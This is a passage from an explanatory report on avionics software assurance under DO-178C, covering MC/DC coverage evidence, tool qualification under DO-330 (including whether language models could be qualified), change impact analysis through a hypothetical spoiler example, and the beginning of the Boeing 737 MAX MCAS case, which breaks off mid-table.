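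Structural coverage is less reliable at finding orphans like line 7, which retracts the spoilers whenever the flaps are up. If every test leaves the flaps down, the command in line 7 never runs and shows up as a coverage gap. But if a tester had the flaps up during T2, the command would run, the spoilers would stay retracted as T2 expects, and the gap would disappear. The official clarification of DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, guards against this by counting code as exercised only when the tests have compared its behaviour with the requirements it traces to. Line 7 traces to no requirement, so the developer needs the trace data as well as the coverage percentage.

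### Code that the compiler adds

Developers usually measure coverage on source code, but the aircraft runs object code, and a compiler can add instructions that match no line of the source. If the spoiler function were written in Ada and `count` were restricted to the range 0 to 10, the compiler might add a check on each change to `count` and a jump to an error routine. Tests could cover all the source without taking that jump. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement in logic-heavy code may cover 75% or less of the object code.

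At Level A, the developer must identify any object code that does not trace directly to the source and verify that it is correct. The developer need not repeat MC/DC on all the object code, though Hayhurst and colleagues say many people believe otherwise. For a long time, few tools supported this work. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe a tool they built for an Airbus control system, as part of a workflow that the certification authorities accepted for Level A.

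Chilenski and Kurtz argue that Levels B and C need this tracing too when developers use object-oriented languages, whose compilers add code to create and destroy objects. They also reject branch coverage of the object code as a substitute for MC/DC. For example, a program compiled from line 4 skips B when A is true, and skips C when A and B are both false. TFT, FTF and FFT, the same three tests that satisfied the split version, take every branch in the object code but never show wheel speed changing the result.

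### Data and control coupling

Components can each have full coverage and still fail when they work together. At Levels A to C, the developer must therefore also show that the tests exercise the coupling between components. Data coupling is a component's dependence on data that it does not fully control. Control coupling is the influence of one component on whether, when or how another runs.

In the spoiler example, LLR-5 requires the spoiler function to wait for ten consecutive cycles so that a flickering strut switch cannot trigger the spoilers. Suppose a separate component reads the switches and updates its results only every 250 milliseconds. The spoiler function, which runs every 50 milliseconds, would read each result five times, so its ten readings would reflect only two actual readings of the switches. Most of the protection would be lost, but no line in either component would show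 up as uncovered. An example of control coupling would be a scheduler that skips the spoiler function when the computer is busy, which would lengthen the half-second wait.

DO-178B graded the measures for decisions by level but did not grade this analysis in the same way. Chilenski and Kurtz list as an open question whether it should.

### The HETE-2 satellite

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tried MC/DC on the software that pointed HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. The software had about 6,000 lines of C and ran in ten modes, from tumbling after release to steady observation. They first tested each mode on a simulator, working only from the specification. Then they measured MC/DC coverage and wrote more tests to cover what the first tests had missed.

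Most of the uncovered code handled errors. No test had simulated a sensor failure, for example, so the code that switched to the backup magnetometer had never run. One function that limited the satellite's magnetic coils was dead code, because another part of the program already did the same job. Nobody had written tests for several checks, including one on the power supply's voltage, because they were not in the specification.

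Most of the new tests passed, but some exposed real faults. For example, an invalid magnetometer value crashed the program. The coverage analysis itself revealed another fault. The program originally used a single 0 or 1 to record whether the satellite's four solar paddles had opened. The developers later changed this record to four bits, one per paddle, but didn't update every place that read it. Some code still compared the record with 1, so it behaved as if the paddles were stowed when all four were open. The program then used the wrong figures for the satellite's resistance to turning, though the effect was too small to notice in the simulations.

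This is good evidence for measuring structural coverage, but weaker for MC/DC in particular. Dupuy and Leveson conclude that a lower level of coverage would not have been enough. But they found only one problem solely because of MC/DC, and they judged that it would have done no damage. Decision coverage would also have found the paddle fault, although they regard that as luck because it depended on the programmer having used "or" instead of "and".

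Analyzing coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Little of that was due to MC/DC, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. The study had no comparison group, and spending the same time on more tests from the specification might have found some of the same faults.

### Tests generated to reach coverage

A tool can generate tests automatically until it reaches a coverage target. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues measured how well such tests find faults. They used four cockpit display and flight guidance systems from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. For each system they made 250 faulty versions, each with one small change, such as a different operator. They compared tests generated to reach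 MC/DC with random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median share of faults found when the tests checked only the system's outputs.

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, first part | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, second part | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
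| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The random tests did better on all four avionics systems. The generated tests did better on the other three systems, where random inputs left much of the code unreached, but they still missed more than half the faults.

Gay and colleagues attribute much of the problem to effects that never reach an output. In the spoiler function, a tool could cover line 4 with single-cycle tests. LLR-5 requires ten cycles before the spoilers extend, so the command would be "retract" in every test, whether or not line 4 was correct. A person testing HLR-1 would wait for the spoilers to move.

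To deal with this, they tried a stricter measure, Observable MC/DC, which requires the effect of each condition to reach an output. Tests generated for it found between 90% and 98% of the faults in the four avionics systems, and now beat random tests of the same length on all four. On the two cockpit display systems, part of the improvement probably came from having more tests, since the random tests also did better than before. On the two flight guidance systems, the random tests did slightly worse.

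They also tried using MC/DC coverage to select from existing tests, keeping only those in a random pool that increased coverage. On the avionics systems, the selected tests found between 0.4 and 5.3 percentage points more faults than unselected random tests of the same length. This benefit was small, but MC/DC coverage had done badly when used as a target.

### Whether the coverage is worth its cost

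Critics of MC/DC say it costs too much for the faults it finds. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) provides the broadest evidence that coverage is only weakly linked to fault-finding. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each set caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among sets of equal size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was much weaker. For a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero, on a scale where 1 means that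 the sets rank in the same order by coverage as by faults caught. For another program, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault-finding no better than simple ones, and Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement may raise costs without raising quality.

Inozemtseva and Holmes's data does not fully support that conclusion. They measured a related form of coverage, which requires every combination of conditions, rather than MC/DC itself. Their test sets also rarely reached high coverage, since even the developers' complete tests ran only 27% to 91% of the statements. Some earlier studies had found that coverage begins to predict fault-finding only when it is very high. Inozemtseva and Holmes reasonably reply that most developers cannot reach such levels, but aircraft developers have to account for every gap in coverage.

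Defenders of MC/DC answer that these experiments evaluate coverage as a way of choosing tests, whereas certification uses it to check tests and requirements that have already been written and reviewed. Dupuy and Leveson's work on HETE-2 supports this argument, because gaps in coverage led them to missing tests, a dead function and behaviour that the specification had left out. The last two findings would not have counted in an experiment that scores tests by how many artificial faults they detect.

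This is a good defence of structural coverage in general, but a weaker one of the step from decision coverage to MC/DC, which exposed only one fault, a harmless one, on HETE-2. The experiments by Gay and colleagues give that step more support. On all seven systems, tests generated for MC/DC found more faults than tests generated for decision coverage, with 79.8% against 34.2% for lateral flight guidance. Part of that gap probably reflects larger sets of tests, since random tests of matching length also improved, from 57.6% to 93.4%. Gay and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and Lau that found MC/DC cost-effective compared with other measures, but they point out that it did not rule out that MC/DC tests do well simply because there are many of them. The clearest argument for the step is the spoiler example, in which tests can achieve decision coverage without revealing that the program ignores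 the throttles. A careful tester working from the requirements would probably catch that mistake anyway, but MC/DC provides a check on whether the tester was careful.

The figures also depend on the tools that produce them. Most coverage tools insert extra instructions into the program to record what runs, so developers usually repeat the tests on the unaltered program and compare the results. The definitions of coverage are also open to interpretation. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) ran a trial set of checks on three coverage tools and found anomalies in all three.

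## Using tools in place of human review

Faults in coverage tools matter because developers rarely recount the figures by hand. However a tool works, developers only have to qualify it if they don't check its output as they would a colleague's work.

Compilers usually go unqualified, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE. Developers test the object code anyway, which also checks the compiler's output. When a developer relies on a tool to skip a check, DO-178C calls for the tool to give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

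### DO-330's criteria and levels

DO-178C classifies tools by the harm an error in them could cause, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out the evidence required for each class.

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the flight software, so the tool could insert an error. Code generators are the main example.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could miss an error, and the developer uses its results to drop other work besides the check that the tool performs.
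- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the developer drops only the check that the tool performs.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or 3, depending on what the developer claims for it. Suppose an analysis program searches the spoiler code for arithmetic overflows. If it only replaces that part of the code review, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also leaves out the instructions that would catch an overflow in flight, because the program found no overflows, criterion 2 applies. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on successive filters to catch errors, and that a developer who relies on the tool to justify leaving out such a check is removing one of them.

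The criterion and the software's level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table uses the FAA's figures.

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, with other work dropped too (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
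| Miss an error, with only its own check dropped (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-1, the tool's developers must do roughly what DO-178C requires for flight software, including detailed requirements, design and code reviews, tests and coverage analysis. The tests must also exercise the external routines the tool calls, such as those that manage files. TQL-2 and TQL-3 relax some of these requirements. At TQL-4, the developers must still describe everything the tool does and verify that the tool matches the description.

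TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box, so qualifying it requires no information from the company that made it. The user writes down what the project needs from the tool, tests whether it meets those needs in the user's own environment, and considers whether any known defects matter.

### What reopens a qualification

A qualification applies to one project, although vendors sell packages of evidence that reduce the work of repeating it. Pothon describes three cases for a tool that a developer has already qualified:

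- If the tool's version, its requirements, its supporting data and its environment are all unchanged, the developer can reuse it at the same level or a lower one.
- If only the environment changes, for example because the developer buys new workstations, the user can assess the effect without the tool's makers. The user has to show that the makers' tests still represent the new environment, and review the checks made in the old one.
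- If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis must identify which verification to repeat.

In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) interprets these rules as placing the burden of proof on the applicant, so that a qualification lapses unless someone shows that it still holds.

### Code that nobody reads

SCADE, a set of tools now owned by the engineering-software company Ansys, includes a code generator called KCG that is qualified at TQL-1. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) lists Airbus flight controls and Pratt & Whitney engine controls among SCADE's uses. It is a vendor handbook, so its claims about savings need some caution, but it describes in detail which checks the generator replaces.

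Engineers still write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, but then draw the low-level requirements as a diagram in a language with precisely defined rules. For the spoilers, LLR-4 would be an "or" gate with inputs *weight* and *spinning*, whose output goes into an "and" gate with *idle*. LLR-5 would be a counter. KCG translates the diagram into C or Ada.

Because KCG is qualified, nobody has to review the C code it generates against the low-level requirements, the software architecture or the coding standard, or check that the code is traceable and verifiable. The accuracy check is also unnecessary, except for some parts, such as whether the program runs fast enough and fits in memory. Users must also confirm that KCG reported no errors. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C* notes that they may not edit the generated code.

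Reviewers must still compare the diagram with the high-level requirements, and engineers must send derived requirements, such as the half-second wait, to the safety process. Testers still run the object code on the target computer, using tests written from the high-level requirements. If these tests also exercise the low-level requirements, the developer does not have to write separate tests for them. A second qualified tool measures how much of the diagram the tests cover. Under stated conditions, full coverage of the diagram guarantees full coverage of the C code, including MC/DC. The developer gets credit for both coverage measurements, so this tool falls under criterion 2 and is qualified at TQL-4.

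The compiler remains unqualified. Ansys supplies a sample of C containing every basic construct that KCG can produce, with tests to check that the user's compiler handles them correctly. Users have to confirm that their own code is no more complex than the sample.

Pothon stresses that a code generator does not verify the model it translates, and that its qualification shows only that the code contains what is in the model. If a designer wired the flap position into the spoiler diagram, KCG would produce an equivalent of line 7. The C would trace fully to the diagram, so reviewers would have to find the orphan there instead.

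KCG is therefore a limited precedent for flying with code that no person has read, because people have read the diagram, which specifies the program's behaviour as exactly as the code does. A language model that writes C from an English sentence has to fill in whatever the sentence leaves open, such as whether "weight on the wheels" means one landing-gear leg or both.

### What a proof can replace

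Formal methods are another way to reduce human checking. An engineer states a property mathematically and uses a tool to prove that the program has it for every possible input. For the spoiler function, one property is that the software never commands the spoilers to extend unless the throttles have been at idle for the last ten cycles. A proof covers every sequence of inputs that might break this rule, whereas tests can only sample them.

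Under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. A sound analysis can meet many of the objectives that reviews normally meet, such as showing that requirements are consistent and that source code complies with low-level requirements. It can also replace tests of the object code against low-level requirements, if the developer shows that properties proved for the source code also hold for the object code. The developer must then show by other means what structural coverage would have shown, including that the requirements are complete and that there is no extraneous code. Developers must always run some tests on the target computer, because a proof about a program assumes that the processor and sensors behave as described.

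Some automatic checks do not prove that a property always holds. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) surveys a tool that, like Alloy, searches only up to a chosen limit, which here is a number of steps. If an engineer asked whether the spoilers ever extend and set the limit at nine cycles, the search would find no case, because LLR-5 requires ten. The tool can also use induction, which shows that if a property has held for several steps, it must hold at the next, and so covers runs of any length.

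### CompCert

The best-known proof about a development tool concerns CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at Inria, the French computer science institute. They wrote most of the compiler in Coq, a language for programs and proofs. They proved, and Coq checked, that the compiled program does only what the C source allows, provided the source has no undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array.

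CompCert's proof assumes that its mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are right, and that Coq's checker is sound. It does not cover the assembler and linker, which produce the final executable, or how long the program takes to run. It also does not detect mistakes in the source code, so if the programmer types 720 instead of 72, the compiled program will use 720.

Experiments suggest that the proof reduces compiler errors in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to several compilers and found that all of them sometimes produced wrong code. In CompCert, they found such errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. The proof can support the claim that properties survive compilation, which DO-333 requires when proofs replace tests. The proof alone does not qualify the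 compiler, since DO-330 also requires plans, configuration records and tests in the user's environment.

A developer can also prove each output correct instead of proving the generator correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes this approach for Copilot, a language for writing safety monitors (unrelated to the AI assistants of that name). Copilot's generator has had serious faults, including one that produced C code that accessed memory outside a buffer. A companion tool tries to prove that each generated C program matches its specification, so a fault in the generator should make the proof fail.

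### A language model under DO-330

A language model that writes flight code no one checks would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1 at Level A. A model that replaces a human reviewer of source code would fall under criterion 3 and need only TQL-5, even at Level A. Under the rules as written, it would therefore be far easier to qualify a language model to replace the reviewer than to replace the programmer.

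That is probably an accident of how the levels came about. Pothon says the drafters wanted to avoid imposing stricter requirements on existing verification tools, such as a program that checks code against a coding standard. A user can state exactly what such a program should find. For a language model, the user would have to write something like "report every place where the code departs from its requirement", and no practical set of tests would show that the model does so.

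Critics usually give four reasons why a language model cannot be qualified: its output varies, its version keeps changing, nobody can fully specify it, and nobody can put a limit on its errors.

### What freezing the model would solve

Zietsman argues that a model's varying output prevents verification by repeated tests. But the variation ends once the developer stores the generated program, which then behaves like any other program. The output varies mainly because language models normally choose each fragment of text partly at random, and a developer who runs the model can make it always choose the most probable fragment instead. Keeping the hardware and supporting software fixed should remove the remaining variation, which comes from small differences in rounding, particularly on shared servers.

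Freezing the model would also deal with version changes. The developer would need a copy of the weights and a record of the settings and standing instructions, since these affect the output too. The developer could not rely on an online service that its owner might update or withdraw. Moving to a better model would be difficult, because retraining can alter every weight and may leave no old evidence that clearly still applies. For an ordinary tool, by contrast, an impact analysis can often show that a change affects only a few functions.

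### What would remain

A frozen language model still has no complete specification. KCG's makers can write down and test the rule for translating each construct in its language, so the tests support confidence in diagrams that nobody has tried yet. A language model has no such list of rules. It may translate one requirement correctly and fail on another that differs by a single word, and with fixed settings it will do so every time. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but nobody has proved that a language model translates every requirement correctly. Without a complete specification, the model cannot qualify at TQL-1 to TQL-4, which require a description of everything the tool does. TQL-5 does not require one, but it leaves the user with only black-box tests.

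Those tests cannot show that errors are rare enough. If a model produces 3,000 correct functions in a row, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000. That would still allow about ten faulty functions in a program of 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the new functions resemble the tested ones. Freezing the model ensures that the measured rate describes one fixed tool, but it does not lower that rate.

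DO-330 does not require an error rate for conventional tools either, and KCG comes with a list of unresolved defects. The difference is that engineers can often trace a defect in KCG to a particular construct and tell users to avoid it. Human reviewers also miss errors, and DO-178C sets no maximum error rate for them. A language model might one day prove at least as good as a reviewer at Level C or D. Pothon describes building up evidence for such a tool by qualifying it at TQL-5, keeping the later checks, and proposing to drop some of them if they never find an error. With a language model, developers would probably have to start collecting this evidence again for each new version.

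### Using the model without qualifying it

None of these obstacles prevents a developer from using a language model to write flight software today. The Forum for Aeronautical Software states that a tool needs no qualification if the developer verifies its output independently of the tool. The model's code is then treated like a human programmer's, which is not assumed to be correct either. A developer can also use a model as an extra reviewer without qualifying it, as long as nobody counts its review towards an objective.

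The saving is limited, however, because the output still has to be checked. Ansys estimates that verification can take up to 80% of the budget for high-integrity software. To reduce that share, the developer needs a qualified tool to check the untrusted one. DO-330's supporting material discusses this arrangement, and Pothon lists two main concerns, which are that the qualified tool has to cover every objective that applies to the output and that a single mistake must not affect both tools. Two language models trained on much the same text would therefore be a poor pair, while a language model and a proof tool have much less in common.

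*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0 were given written requirements and C code from a set of Lockheed Martin control problems. The models turned the requirements into assertions, which are statements that must hold when the program runs, and ESBMC checked the code against them. If a model mistranslated a requirement, an error could still get through. For example, code that wrongly accepted weight on either leg could pass an assertion containing the same mistake. Somebody would have to compare each assertion with its requirement, but an assertion may be only a line or two long.

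## Deciding what a change must reopen

Reviews, coverage figures and proofs apply to one version of a program, but an airliner may fly for decades and its software changes during that time. After each change, the developer has to decide how much of the old evidence still holds. Repeating everything would cost too much, so engineers use change impact analysis to try to work out which requirements, code, tests and safety assessments the change affects.

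### From problem report to approval

A change usually starts with a problem report, which describes something wrong, or a change request, which asks for something new. DO-178C covers problem reporting, change control and change review in section 7, and changes to existing software in section 12. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer records the problem and identifies the approved version that the change will start from.
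2. Engineers follow the trace links up and down from the item they intend to change, and list everything the change could affect.
3. If the change alters the software's behaviour or an assumption behind the hazard assessment, they send it to the safety engineers.
4. The developer classifies the change as major or minor, which determines how closely the regulator examines it.
5. Engineers make the change and repeat the affected reviews, tests and coverage measurements.
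6. The developer summarises the analysis in the certification plan or the final summary of the work.

Before any of this, if the software was approved under an older version of the standard, the FAA requires the developer to look for safety problems in the software's service record and confirm that its level is high enough for the new use.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes separate guidance for aircraft systems, ARP4754B, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a summary by the vendor Jama Software, this edition has an expanded section on modification and reuse that requires a documented change impact analysis.

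Following trace links is only part of the analysis. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) lists ten analyses, only one of which is about traceability. Others cover spare memory and processor time, the flow of data and control between components, the tools that build the program, and operational characteristics such as limits and filters. The agency replaced the order in 2018, but it is still a useful checklist. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) is shorter, and adds that the analysis should consider items the change affects as well as those engineers edit.

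### Major and minor changes

In the United States, a minor change is one that has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The FAA lets certain applicants approve minor changes before submitting the supporting data, but it must approve major changes itself.

The European definition is similar, but the guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* is more specific about software. A change to the executable code of Level A or B software should count as major if a failure could have major or worse effects, unless the change only varies a parameter within a range the developer has already verified. A change is also major if it affects a function whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous.

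A range that the developer has "already verified" may offer less assurance than it seems to. If the original tests covered every wheel-speed threshold from 60 to 80 knots, they showed that the spoiler code correctly applies whichever threshold it contains, but not that the safety engineers had considered an aircraft whose spoilers extend at 60 knots.

### Lowering the wheel-speed threshold

Suppose pilots report that the spoilers sometimes extend late on wet runways, where tyres slide on a film of water and spin up slowly. The developer proposes lowering the threshold from 72 knots to 66. The table lists what an engineer would find by following the links and the flow of data. T4 is the test the developer added earlier for LLR-2.

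| Item | How the engineer gets there | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| LLR-2 (wheel speed) | Starting point | Change 72 to 66 and review again |
| HLR-1 (extend) | Up from LLR-2 | Change 72 to 66 and review again |
| HLR-2 (retract at all other times) | Defined by reference to HLR-1 | Keep the wording, but check the result, because "all other times" now covers less |
| SYS-1, SYS-2 | Up from HLR-1 | Check that the aircraft still meets both |
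| Code line 2 | Down from LLR-2 | Change 72 to 66 and review again |
| LLR-4, LLR-5 and code lines 4 to 6 | They use the value of *spinning* | No edits, but check that they still work as intended |
| T4 | Down from LLR-2 | Rewrite, because 71 knots is now above the threshold |
| T1, T2, T3 | Down from the other low-level requirements | Run again unchanged |
| Hazard: spoilers extend in flight (catastrophic) | Up from SYS-2 | Confirm that nothing can spin the wheels to 66 knots before touchdown |
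| Hazard: spoilers fail to extend after landing (hazardous) | Up from SYS-1 | Confirm that the change helps |

The trace data that DO-178C requires stops at the system requirements, so the engineer can reach the last two rows only if the system engineers have linked those requirements to the hazard assessment.

Under EASA's guidance, this change is major even if the original tests covered a threshold of 66 knots, because it affects a function that could fail catastrophically. The regulator is therefore involved, but will mostly be looking at the developer's own list.

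### The bounced landing

Suppose the hazard assessment has a third entry, for an aircraft that bounces on landing. Its struts extend as it leaves the runway, but its wheels keep turning, so *Spinning* stays true for a while and the spoilers stay up when the aircraft needs lift again.

If a brief touch spins the wheels up to 76 knots and they lose two knots a second in the air, the spoilers retract after two seconds with the threshold at 72 knots. The safety engineers decided that two seconds with the spoilers deployed would cause a hard second touchdown at worst. They graded the hazard as major rather than hazardous, and noted that the grade did not depend on anything the pilots did.

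With the threshold at 66, the spoilers stay up for five seconds. The pilots can retract them sooner by pushing the throttles forward, so the outcome now depends on how quickly they react, and nobody has assessed that. The hazard may need a higher grade, or the change may need a different design.

No link in the table leads to this entry. The safety engineers found the two seconds acceptable, so they wrote no requirement about bounces that could be linked to it. SYS-2 forbids extension in flight, but the software team could easily read "in flight" as "before touchdown" and still complete every row of the table correctly and pass every test.

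A hazard's grade can also depend on limits to the software's authority, meaning how far it can move something. If wheel speed alone could raise the spoilers only a third of the way, the safety engineers might accept a lower grade for early extension. A later change to full travel would remove the reason for the lower grade, much as a late increase in authority did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Why safety assumptions are easy to miss

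Under the existing rule for derived requirements, the new threshold might get a safety review. No system requirement mentions 72 knots, so a strict reviewer would call that figure a derived requirement and send any change in it to the safety engineers. But if the developer originally recorded HLR-1 as an ordinary refinement of SYS-1, nothing in the trace data would indicate that they should review the change.

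The people who know about the assumption may also work for a different company. Aircraft manufacturers often buy equipment from suppliers who write its software, but the manufacturer keeps the hazard assessment, so a supplier's engineer may never have seen the entry about bounces. In its 2003 order, the FAA warned that suppliers may lack the expertise to judge whether a problem in their component affects the safety of the aircraft.

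Under the same order, a software team can answer only some of the questions alone. For technical effects, which the team can measure, the order gives example thresholds, such as less than 5% of memory or 10% of processor time left to spare, or more than half of the coupling coverage analysis to redo. The order also covers whether the change reduces safety margins, alters crew procedures or adds to the pilots' workload, but it gives no figures for these questions, and somebody who knows how crews fly the aircraft has to answer them.

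*Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016), a Boeing study for the FAA, identifies inadequate change impact analysis as one of four root causes of problems with requirements. The study drew on eight real cases and questionnaires to experienced engineers, so it cannot show how common the problem is. DeSalvo and Fogarty concluded from discussions with dozens of suppliers and authorised representatives that people had no consistent understanding of which requirements count as safety requirements. They warn that this makes people more likely to change software without fully understanding the effect on safety.

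DeSalvo and Fogarty recommend tagging every requirement that comes from the safety analysis, so that anyone who proposes changing one can see that it matters. This would help with many changes, but perhaps not with the wheel-speed threshold. They advise against tagging requirements for normal performance, such as accuracy, range and gains, and an engineer could easily put a threshold in that group. They also say that even with tags, someone who understands the system still has to do the analysis.

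A more direct remedy would be to record the assumption itself, for example "after a bounce, the spoilers retract within two seconds", and link it to HLR-1 so that anyone changing the threshold would find it. This works only for assumptions that the safety engineers know they are making, and the Warsaw accident suggests that some important ones are hard to notice in advance.

### Reusing software on another aircraft

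A manufacturer can install existing software on a new aircraft without editing any code, so a check for edited code would miss the change. DO-178C therefore lists a change of aircraft among the cases to consider under previously developed software. The FAA allows the original approval to support the new installation if the service record and software level are acceptable and the software needs no modification.

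The 2003 order made an exception for significantly different operational use. Its example is an air data computer, which calculates speed and altitude from air pressure, approved for piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet. If a manufacturer wants to install it on a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet, the software needs assurance under DO-178B, the standard at the time. For reuse of requirements, code and test results in general, the order also called for the same target computer, the same operational use and an equivalent range of inputs.

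The spoiler software shows why the range of inputs matters. Suppose the manufacturer installs it, with the original threshold, on a small turboprop that lands at 78 knots. On a wet runway, the aircraft might slow to below 72 knots before its wheels reached that speed. The wheel-speed condition would then never be met, and the spoilers would depend entirely on the struts. All the trace links would still be correct, and every test would still pass. A long, trouble-free record on the larger aircraft would not reveal the problem, because that aircraft lands much faster. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its makers reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

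### Many small changes

Suppose the developer had lowered the threshold by two knots on three separate occasions. Each change would have kept the spoilers up for one more second after a bounce, and a busy analyst might have thought each too small to matter. In its best practices, the FAA tells the developer to identify the released version on which the new software will build. That version is the right starting point for finding edited code, but the safety engineers accepted the two seconds for a version three releases earlier.

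DeSalvo and Fogarty found a similar gap between systems. A change in one system may have a small, acceptable effect on another, and existing processes may not account for the combined effect of several such changes.

Regulators consider accumulated changes when they decide which edition of the regulations a modified aircraft must meet. A "significant" change generally brings in the current regulations, and one test of significance is whether the assumptions used for certification still hold. In July 2026 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, published its *Addendum to Final Report*. Under the committee's proposed definition, an assessment of significance would account for all previous relevant design changes to the original product. The committee also wants a repeated, standard method for finding the areas that a change affects.

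These proposals would probably not have caught the spoiler changes. The committee recommends clearly defining "assumptions used for certification", but it ties the definition to the key characteristics of the whole product, which would be unlikely to include two seconds of spoiler extension. In Europe, EASA automatically treats minor changes as not significant, so if the developer had wrongly classified all three threshold changes as minor, none would have led to a review of the total change.

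### Signs that an analysis was too narrow

An assessor who reads a change impact analysis can look for several warning signs:

- The list of affected items is the same as the list of edited items.
- The analysis stops at the system requirements and does not cite any entry in the hazard assessment, or cites an old edition of it.
- It claims "no safety impact" without giving a reason or naming a safety engineer who agreed.
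- The supplier wrote it alone, and the manufacturer's only contribution was a signature.
- It reports memory and timing margins in detail but does not mention crew procedures, workload or the pilots' manual.
- It relies on a requirement having no safety tag.
- It compares the new version only with the previous release, although the same value or function has changed several times.
- It treats reused software as unchanged because the code is identical, and does not compare the speeds, altitudes or other inputs on the two aircraft.

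Some of these signs will also appear in sound analyses, because many changes are narrow and the FAA's order allowed a brief analysis for simple or less critical ones. For a change like the new threshold, the assessor can also ask the safety engineers which hazard grades depend on how quickly the spoilers retract. If they mention the bounced landing and it is missing from the analysis, the developer has more work to do.

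## Changes that escaped safety reassessment

The wheel-speed threshold was hypothetical, but investigators have studied real changes to aircraft and rockets whose effect on safety the developers misjudged. In each case, the useful questions are what the developer changed, what it should have reassessed as a result, what it did reassess, and who knew.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

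### MCAS as first specified

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing's tests and analysis showed that the engines would probably harm the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The control column must not become easier to pull as the pilot raises the nose towards a stall, and on the MAX it might have done so. MCAS dealt with this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. According to the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing also wanted MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

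Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and limited it to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In late 2012, Boeing used a simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The company classed the hazard as major, two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement at once, pull back on the column, and then use the electric trim switches to return the stabiliser to its previous position.

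In these tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a fault that could trigger MCAS, such as a false angle-of-attack reading. On the real aircraft, a falsely high reading also activates the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The simulator pilots therefore had to deal only with the stabiliser movement, without the stall warning and conflicting displays that the Lion Air crew faced at the same time.

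### The extension to low speed

During flight testing, the MAX behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case too. Slower air pushes less on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed.

| | As first specified | After March 2016, at low speed |
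|---|---|---|
| Furthest MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
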